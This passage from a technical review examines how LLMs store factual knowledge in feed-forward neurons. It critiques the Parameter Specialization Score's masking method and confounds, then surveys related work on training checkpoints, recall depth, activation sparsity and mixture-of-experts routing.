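For the robust model, the gaps add up to 0.47. Their average is 0.094, and dividing by 0.75 gives a PSS of 0.125. For the fragile model, the gaps add up to 0.16, the average is 0.032 and the PSS is 0.043. The two models have the same gap at 10%, but the robust model's score is almost three times as high, largely because it keeps working at higher percentages.

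Real models can also fail suddenly. Qin et al. (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, masked neurons one after another in order of their importance to the whole model and found that performance collapsed at a critical threshold. The contrast is meant to leave such neurons out, but a mask that covers half of the vectors in most layers could easily include some.

The robust model's gap rises and then falls, as did the gaps Hong and colleagues plotted for real models. Those gaps peaked when the mask covered about 5% to 20% of the vectors, then shrank towards zero. The researchers conclude that vectors lower in the ranking are less specialised and carry more superposition.

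Lower-ranked vectors may be less specialised, but the gap would shrink even if they weren't. The masks are cumulative, so the 50% mask still includes the top 10%, and by then the score on concept questions has little further to fall. Between the 20% and 50% masks, the robust model's score drops by 0.25 on concept questions and 0.40 on unrelated ones, because the concept score reaches the level of guessing first. Masking only lower-ranked vectors, such as those between 40% and 50% in the ranking, would test whether they are less specialised.

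### Thousands of vectors per concept

Even the smallest mask used in the score removes many value vectors. Llama-2-7B has 27 layers after the fifth, each with 11,008 value vectors, so masking 10% of these vectors removes about 29,700 and masking 50% removes about 148,600. For comparison, Yu and Ananiadou more than halved the average probability of the right answer in the earlier Llama-7B by masking ten feed-forward neurons.

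A high PSS therefore doesn't mean that a concept uses few vectors. The gap could be the same whether all 29,700 vectors contribute a little to the model's knowledge of Lyon or only 50 matter for it and the rest have no effect on any of the questions. One could measure compactness by finding the smallest mask that removes, say, half of what the model knows about Lyon and counting the vectors in it.

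A high PSS doesn't show that each vector serves only one concept. Each concept's mask covers 10% of the vectors in each layer, so the average vector is in the masks of about 52 of the 525 concepts. This number is the same for every model because it follows from the size of the mask. The PSS can differ between models only because masks of the same size do different amounts of damage to performance on concept questions and unrelated ones. It is therefore an indirect measure of how narrowly large groups of vectors are specialised.

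The measure can also count vectors that related subjects share as specialised. Replacing the unrelated questions with questions about other French cities would show whether the masked vectors are specialised for Lyon or for France.

### Choosing and scoring with the same questions

Hong and colleagues use the same ten questions to choose which vectors to mask and to measure the damage, so it is hard to tell whether a mask removes knowledge of Lyon or just the answers to those ten questions. The prompts around the questions do differ. They use a plain question-and-answer prompt to record coefficients, and add solved examples and answer options for the multiple-choice test.

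Suppose the ten facts about Lyon each depend on their own group of vectors, with no overlap. The ranking would pick up all ten groups, since each is unusually active on one of the questions. Masking them would remove all ten answers, so the model would look highly specialised for Lyon, even though an eleventh question about Lyon would be unaffected. This is plausible because in Chen and colleagues' tests, even two wordings of one fact often depended on different neurons.

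A ranking also always produces a top 10%, whether or not any vector is related to the concept. For example, a layer might have no neurons related to Lyon, with every coefficient varying randomly from question to question with a standard deviation of 1. The average over ten questions would then differ from the average over 50 by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1/10 + 1/50), or about 0.35. The procedure would still mask the 10% of neurons with the largest contrasts. If those neurons happened to help with the ten questions on which they were most active, masking them would produce a gap without any specialization for Lyon.

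Held-out questions would help distinguish vectors that carry general knowledge of Lyon from those tied to individual questions. One could choose the vectors with five of the Lyon questions, score the model on the other five, and then swap the two sets. Only vectors that carry general knowledge would still produce a gap. The unrelated questions would need to be split in the same way, because they also affect the ranking through m*ⱼ.

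Real concepts could be compared with a mock concept, made by grouping ten questions about ten different subjects and running the whole procedure on them. A mock concept has no subject for a vector to specialise in, so any gap would come from using the same questions for both selection and scoring. If real concepts had gaps of 0.14 and mock ones had gaps of 0.10, most of the PSS would come from this reuse of questions.

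### Noise and absolute values

The score uses the absolute difference between the two accuracies, so chance differences in either direction count as specialization. Suppose masking lowers accuracy equally on both kinds of question, leaving the model with a 60% chance of answering each one correctly. Its accuracy will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on ten concept questions and about 0.07 on 50 unrelated questions. The expected difference between the two accuracies is zero, but the expected absolute difference is about 0.14. If accuracy was 0.75 before masking, a single concept with no specialization would score 0.18 on average.

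How much this matters depends on the order of the calculation, which Hong and colleagues don't state. If they calculated an absolute gap for each concept and then averaged the gaps, noise alone would give nearly every model a substantial score. Their lowest published score is 0.019, so they probably combined the answers for all concepts first and then took the absolute value. With 5,250 concept questions, noise would then contribute about 0.01 or less, which is negligible for a PSS of 0.15 but not for one of 0.02.

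Noise is a bigger problem when there are fewer concepts. For the ten concepts used in the same paper's training experiments, this calculation gives a score of about 0.06 by chance. Keeping the sign of each gap would let positive and negative errors cancel.

The formula also doesn't correct for differences in accuracy that existed before masking. If a model starts with an accuracy of 0.60 on one concept's questions and 0.75 on unrelated ones, a mask with no effect still leaves a gap of 0.15 and gives a score of 0.20. Across all 525 concepts, these differences mostly cancel, because questions about each concept also serve as unrelated questions for others. They don't cancel when the score covers only rare concepts, because rare concepts start with lower accuracy and the unrelated questions come from the whole benchmark. Comparing how far each accuracy falls after masking would avoid this problem.

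### How accuracy limits the score

A model can't lose knowledge it never had, so its accuracy before masking limits its PSS. Let *c* be the accuracy that remains once the model's knowledge is gone. With four options and random guessing, this is 0.25. In the best case, masking removes all knowledge of the concept and nothing else, so that Cₖ = c and Gₖ = A. The score is then

(A − c) / A = 1 − c/A

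The limit rises with accuracy:

| Accuracy before masking | Highest possible PSS if c = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 |

The formula therefore creates some correlation between accuracy and the PSS. Suppose that masking removes a fifth of a model's knowledge of each concept, measured as accuracy above guessing, and leaves everything else intact. The score is 0.2 × (1 − c/A), which is 0.10 for a model with an accuracy of 0.50 and 0.14 for one with an accuracy of 0.90. By this definition, the two models' vectors are equally specialised, but the more accurate model scores higher. Dividing the gap by A − c instead of A would give both models a score of 0.20.

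The effect is too small to explain most of the reported differences, at least among models that do reasonably well on SpecWiki. Between the smallest and largest Qwen1.5 models, accuracy rises from 0.61 to 0.82 and the limit rises by less than a fifth, but the scores differ almost tenfold. The limit matters much more for models whose accuracy is close to guessing.

In their training experiments, Hong and colleagues list a PSS of 0.67 for the original Llama-2-7B. This is above the PSS limit of 0.58, so it is probably a misprint for 0.067.

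The limit assumes that unrelated accuracy doesn't rise above its starting point, but it did rise in several models when the mask covered 5% to 10% of the vectors. The researchers attribute the improvement to less interference from irrelevant information. They tested the masks on the same questions they had used to choose them, so the improvement might not carry over to new questions.

The value of *c* is also uncertain. Hong and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 2 at different stages of its training, and the early versions had an accuracy close to zero. Random guessing among four options should give about 25%, so these versions probably often failed to produce a recognisable answer. A heavily masked model might fail in the same way, in which case *c* would be closer to zero and the limit closer to 1.

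This also means that a low score can result from losing the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. If a mask stops the model from writing a letter, both accuracies fall to zero and the gap disappears, even if the model retains much of its knowledge about Lyon and other subjects. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four letters would avoid this, because it always yields an answer. The open-ended format lowers *c* because there are no options to guess from, and Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern across models when they used it. This makes guessing a less likely explanation for their results, but a model that can no longer write coherent sentences will fail the open-ended test too.

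### Comparing different architectures

The effect of masking 10% of the vectors depends on the model's activation function. In a ReLU layer, many coefficients are already zero, so masking their vectors does nothing. Suppose a ReLU layer has 10,000 neurons, of which only 600 are ever active on the Lyon questions or the unrelated ones. The 10% mask could then cover all 600 plus 400 inactive ones, and enlarging it to 20% would change nothing. In a gated layer with Swish, almost every coefficient is nonzero, so enlarging the mask removes something more each time.

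Most of the 20 models have gated layers, but GPT-J, Pythia, Falcon and MPT have ungated ones with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. GELU rarely gives exact zeros, though it can give many values close to zero. These four are also among the older models in the comparison, so if they score low, it is hard to tell whether the cause is their architecture, training data or limited knowledge.

The models also differ in depth: Qwen1.5-0.5B has 24 layers and Qwen1.5-14B has 40. Leaving the first five unmasked therefore exempts 21% of the smaller model's layers and 12.5% of the larger one's at every level of masking. The larger exempt share might make the smaller model more robust, or it might hide more of its specialised vectors, so it could raise or lower the score.

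### Random masks and matched damage

The masking test in the first version of Hong and colleagues' paper includes no held-out questions, random masks or matched damage. The researchers use random vectors only in the training experiments, where they compare training the most active vectors with training the same number of random ones.

Random masks would show how well each model tolerates losing a given share of its vectors. If masking a random 20% already reduces one model to guessing but barely affects another, their scores at that level mostly reflect robustness. The random vectors should have coefficients about as large as the selected ones, because removing thousands of nearly inactive vectors would do little damage. Masks chosen for other concepts would be even better, because they contain the same number of vectors and are selected by the same procedure. For example, one could apply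 Obama's mask to the Lyon questions and compare the damage with that from Lyon's own mask.

A more direct way to deal with fragile models would be to match the damage rather than the share of vectors masked. One would enlarge each model's mask until its accuracy on unrelated questions had fallen by the same amount, and then compare the gaps. In the invented example, the fragile model's accuracy on unrelated questions is 0.62 at the 10% level, where its gap is 0.14. The robust model's accuracy on these questions is 0.66 at 20% and 0.50 at 30%, so it would reach 0.62 with a mask of about 22.5%. Linear interpolation between its gaps at those two levels gives a gap of about 0.15 for that mask. At equal damage, the two models are almost equally specialised, although their PSS values are 0.125 and 0.043.

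## How specialization differs across dense models

A dense model uses all of its feed-forward weights for every token. Hong and colleagues computed the Parameter Specialization Score (PSS) for 20 dense models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Yi, Mistral, GPT-J, Pythia, Falcon and MPT families. None had more than 14 billion parameters, because the researchers' GPUs couldn't handle larger models.

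Models that answered more SpecWiki questions correctly had higher specialization scores. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.92, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.93. Models with high specialization scores also tended to be newer and to do better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The pattern was similar for open-ended questions.

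A gap between old and new models could produce much of this correlation. For example, ten old models might average 50% accuracy and a PSS of 0.05, while ten new ones average 80% and 0.15. If accuracy and PSS varied independently within each group, with standard deviations of 5 percentage points and 0.02, the Pearson correlation would still be about 0.88, but the Spearman correlation would be only about 0.75 because the rankings within each group wouldn't match. The observed 0.93 therefore suggests that accuracy and PSS also rise together among models of similar age.

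Models in a family share much of their design and training data, so the 20 models are not independent cases. Choe and colleagues found that models DeepSeek had derived from Llama and Qwen mostly recalled facts in the same parts of the network as the originals. A correlation of 0.92 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.81 to 0.97 if all 20 models were independent, or about 0.69 to 0.98 if each family counted as one case. The correlation is strong either way, but it can't show which of the many differences between the models matters.

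Hong and colleagues also plotted the gap between unrelated and concept accuracy for eight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. Within a family, the more advanced model tended to have a larger peak gap. New generations usually combine more training text with changes to the architecture, so this comparison doesn't isolate a cause either.

Some of the gap at small masks arises because several models improved on unrelated questions. For example, suppose accuracy starts at 0.60 on both question sets, and the mask raises it to 0.63 on unrelated questions and lowers it to 0.53 on questions about the concept. The gap is 0.10, but only 0.07 of it is lost knowledge of the concept.

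### Larger models of the same generation

Size has a clearer pattern. Sorted by number of parameters, the seven models in Hong and colleagues' size comparison are also in order of PSS, even though two companies built them:

| Model | PSS |
|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.019 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.044 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.057 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.075 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.121 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.138 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.184 |

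Size can't be the only influence, because many of the 20 models have six to eight billion parameters and still differ in their scores.

The two smallest Qwen models both answered 61% of the questions correctly, so accuracy can't explain why the larger one's PSS is more than twice as high. However, scores this low are hard to tell apart. Hong and colleagues give margins of ±0.01 and ±0.02 for the two scores, so the ranges overlap, and chance alone could add about 0.01.

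An accuracy of 61% is surprisingly high for a model with half a billion parameters. Llama-2-7B, which is 14 times larger, correctly answered 60% of questions about ten popular SpecWiki concepts. The small model may often rule out implausible options without having stored the right answer. If so, its accuracy would stay well above 25% even if it lost all its stored facts about a concept.

The next table shows how much this matters. Multiplying the PSS by accuracy gives the average gap. The last two columns show that gap divided by the model's accuracy above guessing, assuming that guessing would get 25% or 50% of the questions right.

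| Model | Accuracy | Average gap (percentage points) | Corrected score, guessing at 25% | Corrected score, guessing at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.61 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.61 | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.73 | 5.5 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.75 | 9.1 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.82 | 15.1 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

The original PSS increases by a factor of almost 10 from the smallest model to the largest. The corrected scores increase by a factor of about 8 if guessing gives 25% accuracy, and about 4.5 if it gives 50%. Accuracy may therefore account for a good part of the increase, but not all of it.

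Having more value vectors does little by itself to raise a model's PSS, because the PSS masks a fixed percentage of them. Suppose each of 10,000 subjects uses 1,000 randomly chosen value vectors, both in a small model with 50,000 vectors and in a large one with 500,000. The average vector serves 200 subjects in the small model and 20 in the large one. In either model, a 10% mask that covers all of Lyon's vectors also covers about 100 of the 1,000 vectors for a jazz musician, because the mask grows with the model. The two models would therefore get about the same PSS, even though the average vector in the large one serves a tenth as many subjects.

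The higher scores of real large models must therefore have another cause. In small models, a subject may depend on more than 10% of the vectors, so the smaller masks would leave much of the knowledge intact. Or large models may be less affected by losing a tenth of the vectors that a subject uses.

### Changes during training

Hong and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B through its training by testing ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way:

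| Training steps | Accuracy on SpecWiki | PSS |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 210,000 | close to zero | close to zero |
| 310,000 to 510,000 | noticeably higher | below 0.1 |
| 610,000 to 910,000 | substantially higher | increasing |

They conclude that specialization emerges only after a model has trained on a certain amount of data. But the early scores are poor evidence for this, because early checkpoints probably often failed to produce recognisable answers. Masking can't create a gap between two accuracies that are both near zero, however specialised the vectors are.

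The model may have learned many of the facts by then. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested 40 early checkpoints of an older 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 160 well-known facts by having it complete sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of". It got 80% right by step 25,000 on a group of relations whose answers are mostly places, and by step 70,000 when the answer was a person's name. They suggest that names took longer because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places. The two OLMo models differ, and SpecWiki's questions are harder, but OLMo 2 probably also learned many facts long before it could answer multiple-choice questions about them.

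Learning to use a fact in a new format may involve other parameters. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, report that facts a model learns on one task often fail to appear on others during training, and that different tasks depend on different parameters for the same fact. This could affect the PSS at every stage, because Hong and colleagues choose the vectors with one format and test the model with another. If a model uses partly different vectors for the two formats, the mask misses some of those used in the test. The PSS could then rise because the formats have come to share more vectors, even if those vectors are no more specialised.

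Hakimi and colleagues also examined which of the OLMo model's 1,024 attention heads (units that work in parallel within attention layers) and 32 feed-forward layers contributed to each token. Between the first checkpoint and the finished model, the number of specialised heads grew proportionally faster than the number of general-purpose heads, which rose from 94 to 233. Heads that contributed only to answers about one relation, such as capitals, increased from 8 to 78, and heads that contributed only to individual answers increased from 11 to 99.

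However, many heads gained or lost their specialised role after step 200,000, when more than two-thirds of training remained. Of the heads tied to individual answers at that step or in the finished model, only about 20% had that role at both points. Feed-forward layers were more stable, but Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer as one unit, so the value vectors within a layer could have changed roles without affecting that result.

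An older study, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), did track individual neurons. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained T5, a dense model, and Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model. They measured how well each neuron's activation distinguished, for instance, true statements about one relation from false ones. They also used correlations between neurons to sort each T5 layer's neurons into 16 groups. About 21% of these groups contained more neurons for factual relations than chance would explain, compared with 6% of randomly formed groups.

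The groups specialized much earlier than the neurons inside them. Zhang and colleagues ranked groups and neurons by how well they did on each test at successive checkpoints. The rankings of groups had largely settled after about 15% of the training, and those of single neurons after about 75%. The rankings of random groups also settled later than those of the real ones, so averaging over many neurons doesn't fully explain the difference. But the researchers chose T5's groups only after training, using the finished model. Rankings can also settle late in training simply because the weights are changing less.

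This order, broad roles before narrow ones, is consistent with the late increase in OLMo 2's PSS. But the studies define specialization differently. A neuron that helps with birthplaces in general would count as specialised for Zhang and colleagues, but masking it would affect questions about many of Hong and colleagues' concepts. Zhang and colleagues also found that disturbing more than about 6% of the neurons in the last four layers did more damage when they chose whole groups than when they chose the same number of neurons individually. Some specialization may therefore belong to groups of neurons that work together, and a test of single value vectors could miss it.

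### Relying on fewer vectors

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, relied on a narrower set of value vectors as training went on. For each neuron, they averaged the absolute value of its coefficient over all the tokens in 2,000 texts. Dividing by the total for the layer gives the neuron's share, pⱼ. The layer's "knowledge entropy" is

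H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

and the model's is the sum over its layers. Entropy is highest when all neurons have equal shares. For four neurons with 25% each, it is 1.39. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, it drops to 0.94. In both models it fell steadily during training and in every layer, most of all in the last.

This could be independent evidence of growing specialization or a sign of the opposite, because Kim and colleagues averaged over all the texts before calculating the entropy. In Layer A of the Beatles example, each man has six value vectors of his own. If the texts mention all four men equally often, the 24 vectors have equal shares and the entropy is at its maximum, even though every vector is narrow. Entropy falls when the same vectors dominate across many different texts, as general-purpose vectors would. Calculating entropy separately for texts about each subject would show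 whether individual subjects come to rely on fewer vectors.

Lower entropy was associated with poorer learning. Kim and colleagues continued training models from different checkpoints on biomedical abstracts, and inserted passages about invented people and things. Models from later checkpoints learned less from these passages and lost more of their existing abilities. Making rarely used vectors more active improved both results, but an earlier checkpoint with the same entropy still did better. Kim and colleagues think that new facts overwrite old ones when a model has few active vectors in which to store them. If so, relying on a small set of vectors makes it harder for a model to learn new facts without losing old ones, which Hong and colleagues' comparison doesn't measure.

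### Popular and obscure subjects

Comparing concepts within one model keeps its size, architecture and training fixed. Hong and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, using 181 popular, 191 moderately popular and 153 obscure concepts from SpecWiki. In both models, accuracy and PSS were lower for less popular concepts, which probably appear less often in the training text.

This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, where frequent features were the most likely to get neurons of their own. It is also somewhat stronger evidence than the comparison between models, because one known bias works against it. Suppose a model answers 60% of unrelated questions correctly, 70% of those about a popular concept and 50% of those about an obscure one. A mask then lowers accuracy on either concept by 20 points and on unrelated questions by 5:

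| Concept | Concept accuracy after masking | Unrelated accuracy after masking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Obscure | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The damage is the same, but the obscure concept scores five times as high because the formula includes the difference that existed before masking. Hong and colleagues still found higher scores for popular concepts, so the real difference could be larger than the one they report. But a model also has less knowledge to lose about an obscure concept, which lowers its score.

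The three groups also contain different kinds of concepts. The largest category is countries in the popular group (13.3%), technology in the middle group (19.9%), and people in the obscure group (21.9%). Questions about a country might depend on more distinctive vectors than questions about a person, regardless of how frequent the country or person is. One could check this by comparing famous people with obscure people.

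How often a subject appears in the training text could also help explain the differences between models and between checkpoints. Longer training exposes a model to every subject more often, and newer models usually train on more text. If the number of mentions drives specialization, a popular subject early in training should have about the same PSS as a rarer subject has later, after the same number of mentions. OLMo would be a good model for this test because its developers have published both the training text and many checkpoints. The test would need a question format that early checkpoints can handle.

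### Where in the network recall happens

The PSS combines all layers after the fifth, so two models could get the same score with their specialised vectors at different depths. In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked at depth in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. They used Yu and Ananiadou's distinction between value neurons, which directly promote an answer, and query neurons, which activate value neurons.

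Many of the questions require two steps, such as asking for the capital of the country where Plainfield Town Hall is located. The model has to identify the country as the United States before it can answer "Washington, D.C." In GPT-J, query neurons in the middle layers were active one or two layers before the value neurons they influenced. Masking the top 100 query neurons in layer 16 lowered the model's performance by 46.2%, and masking those in layer 18 lowered it by 61.9%. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19.

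In Qwen3-8B, both kinds of neuron were deeper in the network and closer together, sometimes in the same layer. Their positions also changed with the topic of the question, while in GPT-J they stayed the same.

| Model | Layers in the model | Query neurons, main text | Value neurons, main text | Query layers edited | Value layers edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 16–18 | 28–30 | 3–8 | 26–28 |
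| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 27–29 | 30–32 | 25–27 | 28–32 |

The exact positions for GPT-J are unreliable. It has only 28 layers, so value neurons can't be in layers 29 and 30, and Yang and colleagues give a very different range for the query layers they edited. Their list of the most important layers for each topic also ranks feed-forward layers identically to attention layers for questions about languages and about sports teams, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The figures for Qwen3-8B differ by only a few layers and consistently place recall mainly in the last third of the network.

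Choe and colleagues found instead that early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT models, but they studied a different position in the prompt. They restored the model's state at the last token of the subject's name, where early layers gather information about the subject. Yang and colleagues measured contributions at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The two findings are compatible because recall can start in early layers at the subject's name and finish in late layers at the end of the prompt.

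Yang and colleagues also masked the 1% of neurons most important for a topic, such as nationalities or capitals. This reduced accuracy on that topic by more than 90% in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, while masking a random 1% reduced it by 9.5% and 8.2% respectively. The mask is much smaller than any in the PSS. However, the neurons may serve a whole topic such as capitals, so the result doesn't show that they are specialised for one country.

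One experiment masked 27 neurons in Qwen3-8B whose value vectors, when projected onto the vocabulary, promoted the right answer to the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of". Accuracy over 1,000 samples dropped to 3.2%, compared with 59.4% when 27 other important neurons that didn't promote the answer were masked. All the samples came from this one prompt, so the experiment shows that a few neurons can matter a great deal for one answer but doesn't show that this is typical.

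The depth of a model's specialised vectors could affect its PSS, because masking a vector in an early layer changes the input to every later layer. A model with its specialised vectors in late layers might therefore lose less of its other knowledge and score higher than a model with them in early layers. Masking vectors in one third of the layers at a time would show how much each third contributes to a model's score.

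### Tolerance for missing neurons

A larger model might score higher because it can do without more of its neurons. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured this tolerance in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. At each token, they kept the largest activations that together made up a chosen fraction of the layer's total absolute activation, and set the rest to zero. For example, if five neurons have activations of 5, 3, −1, 0.5 and 0.5, the absolute values add up to 10. The first two make up 80% of that total, so keeping 80% removes the other three neurons, or 60% of the five. They then looked for the largest share of neurons they could remove while the model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy.

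Larger models generally tolerated more removal. The trend was less regular in Qwen2.5, which Szatkowski and colleagues attribute to its width and depth changing unevenly with size. At larger sizes, instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models also tolerated more removal than the base versions, so the training method matters even when the architecture is the same.

Robustness would raise the PSS, as in the earlier example of a robust and a fragile model. But Szatkowski and colleagues removed the neurons least active at each token, while Hong and colleagues masked those whose activity differs most between a concept and other subjects. A model could easily function without the first kind and still depend heavily on the second.

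Robustness and specialization may also be partly the same thing. If each text needs only a small share of the neurons, and texts on different subjects need different ones, removing inactive neurons will do little harm, and masking the vectors for Lyon will remove little other knowledge. Alternatively, a large model may have many neurons that contribute little to any text, which would make it robust without specialization. Szatkowski and colleagues' results fit both possibilities. Comparing the neurons that remain for different subjects would help distinguish the two, because these neurons should overlap little in the first case and a great deal in the second.

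### Attention and other differences in architecture

The PSS covers only feed-forward layers, so a family that stored more of its knowledge in attention might score lower for that reason alone. Qwen would be the obvious candidate, because Choe and colleagues found signs that it relies on early attention layers. But their results also show that Qwen needs its feed-forward layers. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared in their second test, when they kept the most influential layer of one type in its noisy form:

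| Model | Attention layer | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |

Disrupting the feed-forward layer did about as much damage in Qwen as in Llama. The test may understate attention's role, since information can bypass a single disrupted attention layer. Even so, a large role for attention wouldn't explain Hong and colleagues' results very well. It should lower Qwen's scores, but the scores of the Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 models follow almost the same line when the models are sorted by size.

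Models from the same family can also recall facts differently. When Choe and colleagues blocked layers completely, Llama-3.1-8B depended mainly on early feed-forward layers and Llama-3.2-3B on early attention layers. The number of layers didn't explain such differences, and the researchers couldn't identify the cause.

### What further comparisons could separate

In Hong and colleagues' data, size, release date, accuracy and probably the amount of training text all increase together. The Qwen1.5 comparison separates these factors best because its models belong to one generation, but the larger models still know more, have more layers and may have trained on different amounts of text. The results for popular and obscure concepts avoid these problems and suggest that frequency in the training text matters, but they come from only two models. Size probably has an effect of its own, because frequency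 can't easily explain why a 14-billion-parameter model scores higher than a smaller one trained on the same text.

The Pythia family would allow a cleaner test because its developers trained models of several sizes on the same text in the same order and published checkpoints for each. Hong and colleagues included only the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Measuring specialization across the whole family would separate the effect of model size from that of training data, and comparing checkpoints would show whether a small model trained for longer becomes as specialized as a larger one.

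Other measures give mixed support for the idea that newer and larger models are more specialised. Cammarata's audits suggest that larger models have narrower neurons, but Yona and colleagues found fewer entity cells in Qwen3-8B than in the older Qwen2.5-7B.

There appears to be no published replication of the 20-model comparison, and no test of the PSS on larger dense models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, from April 2026, cites the result but doesn't repeat the comparison. It describes the finding as a trend in the ratio of parameters dedicated to factual knowledge, which the PSS doesn't measure. It also offers a way to check how independent the models are, by comparing which rare facts two models both know and how often they make the same mistakes. Extending the comparison to models with 27 billion parameters should be feasible, because Szatkowski and colleagues masked activations in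 a Gemma 3 model of that size, which is almost twice as large as Hong and colleagues' largest.

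## Specialization in mixture-of-experts models

Hong and colleagues' 20 models are all dense, but many of the largest language models are mixture-of-experts models. Each of their feed-forward layers consists of many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and only a few experts run for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and runs eight experts per layer. Each expert has 768 neurons, so a layer has 98,304 neurons, of which at most 6,144 can be active for a given token.

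### How routing works

A small matrix called the router turns the state x into one score per expert. The layer runs the experts with the highest scores, multiplies each one's output Eₑ(x) by a weight gₑ that depends on its score, and adds up the results:

M = Σ gₑ Eₑ(x), summed over the selected experts

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and runs only the two with the highest scores. A softmax over those two scores gives the first expert a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token. During training, developers usually add a penalty for uneven use of the experts, because otherwise the router tends to send most tokens to a few of them.

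An expert's output is a sum of value vectors, so neuron *j* in expert *e* contributes gₑmⱼvⱼ. A model can therefore specialise at two levels. The router can send an expert only certain tokens, and a neuron can be active on only some of the tokens its expert receives. For instance, an expert might receive both recipes and C++ code but have separate neurons for each.

The Parameter Specialization Score (PSS) would need changes to work on mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in unselected experts are already inactive, so it would have to rank neurons by gₑmⱼ, the expert's gate weight times the neuron's activation, and count this as zero whenever the expert doesn't run. A neuron could then rank high for Lyon just because the router chooses its expert more often for Lyon, even if the neuron responds to everything the expert receives. Recalculating the contrast using only tokens that reach the expert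 would separate the router's selectivity from the neuron's.

The size of the mask is another problem. Masking 10% of a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer removes about 9,830 neurons, more than can be active for one token. If questions about Lyon always used the same eight experts, even the smallest mask in the PSS could remove every neuron they use in that layer. It would be fairer to mask a percentage of the neurons that the questions use.

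### What experts respond to

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, measured how far an expert's tokens differ from the average for its layer. They sorted the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens. If P is the share of an expert's tokens in each cluster and Q is the average share across the layer's experts, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

S = ½ Σ P log₂(P/R) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/R), where R = (P + Q)/2

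Suppose there are only two clusters, code and prose, and the layer averages 50% of each. An expert that receives 90% code scores 0.15, and one that receives only code scores 0.31. Small samples raise the score by chance, so Herbst and colleagues subtract the score expected for an expert that receives the same number of tokens at random. With ten tokens, this baseline is about 0.02, which lowers the first expert's score to 0.13.

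They calculated the score both for the tokens an expert receives and for the tokens its output promotes, using vocabulary projection. These are three experts from the open model OLMoE:

| Expert's apparent role | Input, 10 clusters | Input, 5,000 clusters | Output, 10 clusters | Output, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in mathematical formatting code | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
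| Role-playing games | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Asian and African names | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

In late layers, output scores were generally much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Herbst and colleagues conclude that these experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad domains such as biology. But an expert that promoted words about bees, words about vampires and closing brackets would also score low with ten clusters and high with 5,000. The score therefore shows that an expert's preferences are fine-grained, but not that they are related to one another.

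*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that the inputs routed to a single expert often have little in common. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They then grouped descriptions of all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one cluster if the expert had a single domain, and into about 16.6 if the features were selected at random. On average, they fell into 10.8 clusters in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. One expert responded to both C++ directives and herbs and spices.

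A single cluster per expert is a strict standard, since a medical expert's features for anatomy, drugs and surgery could easily form three clusters. The averages are about a third of the way from random to a single cluster, so experts do have some thematic coherence. Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts mix subjects. Unrelated subjects can share an expert with little interference, as features do in superposition. The penalty for using experts unevenly may also contribute. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, this penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts.

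The two studies also disagree about how well a short description can explain an expert. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe each expert, and most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall. When Lasy and colleagues tried the same method, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, while their own method scored 0.49 and 0.60.

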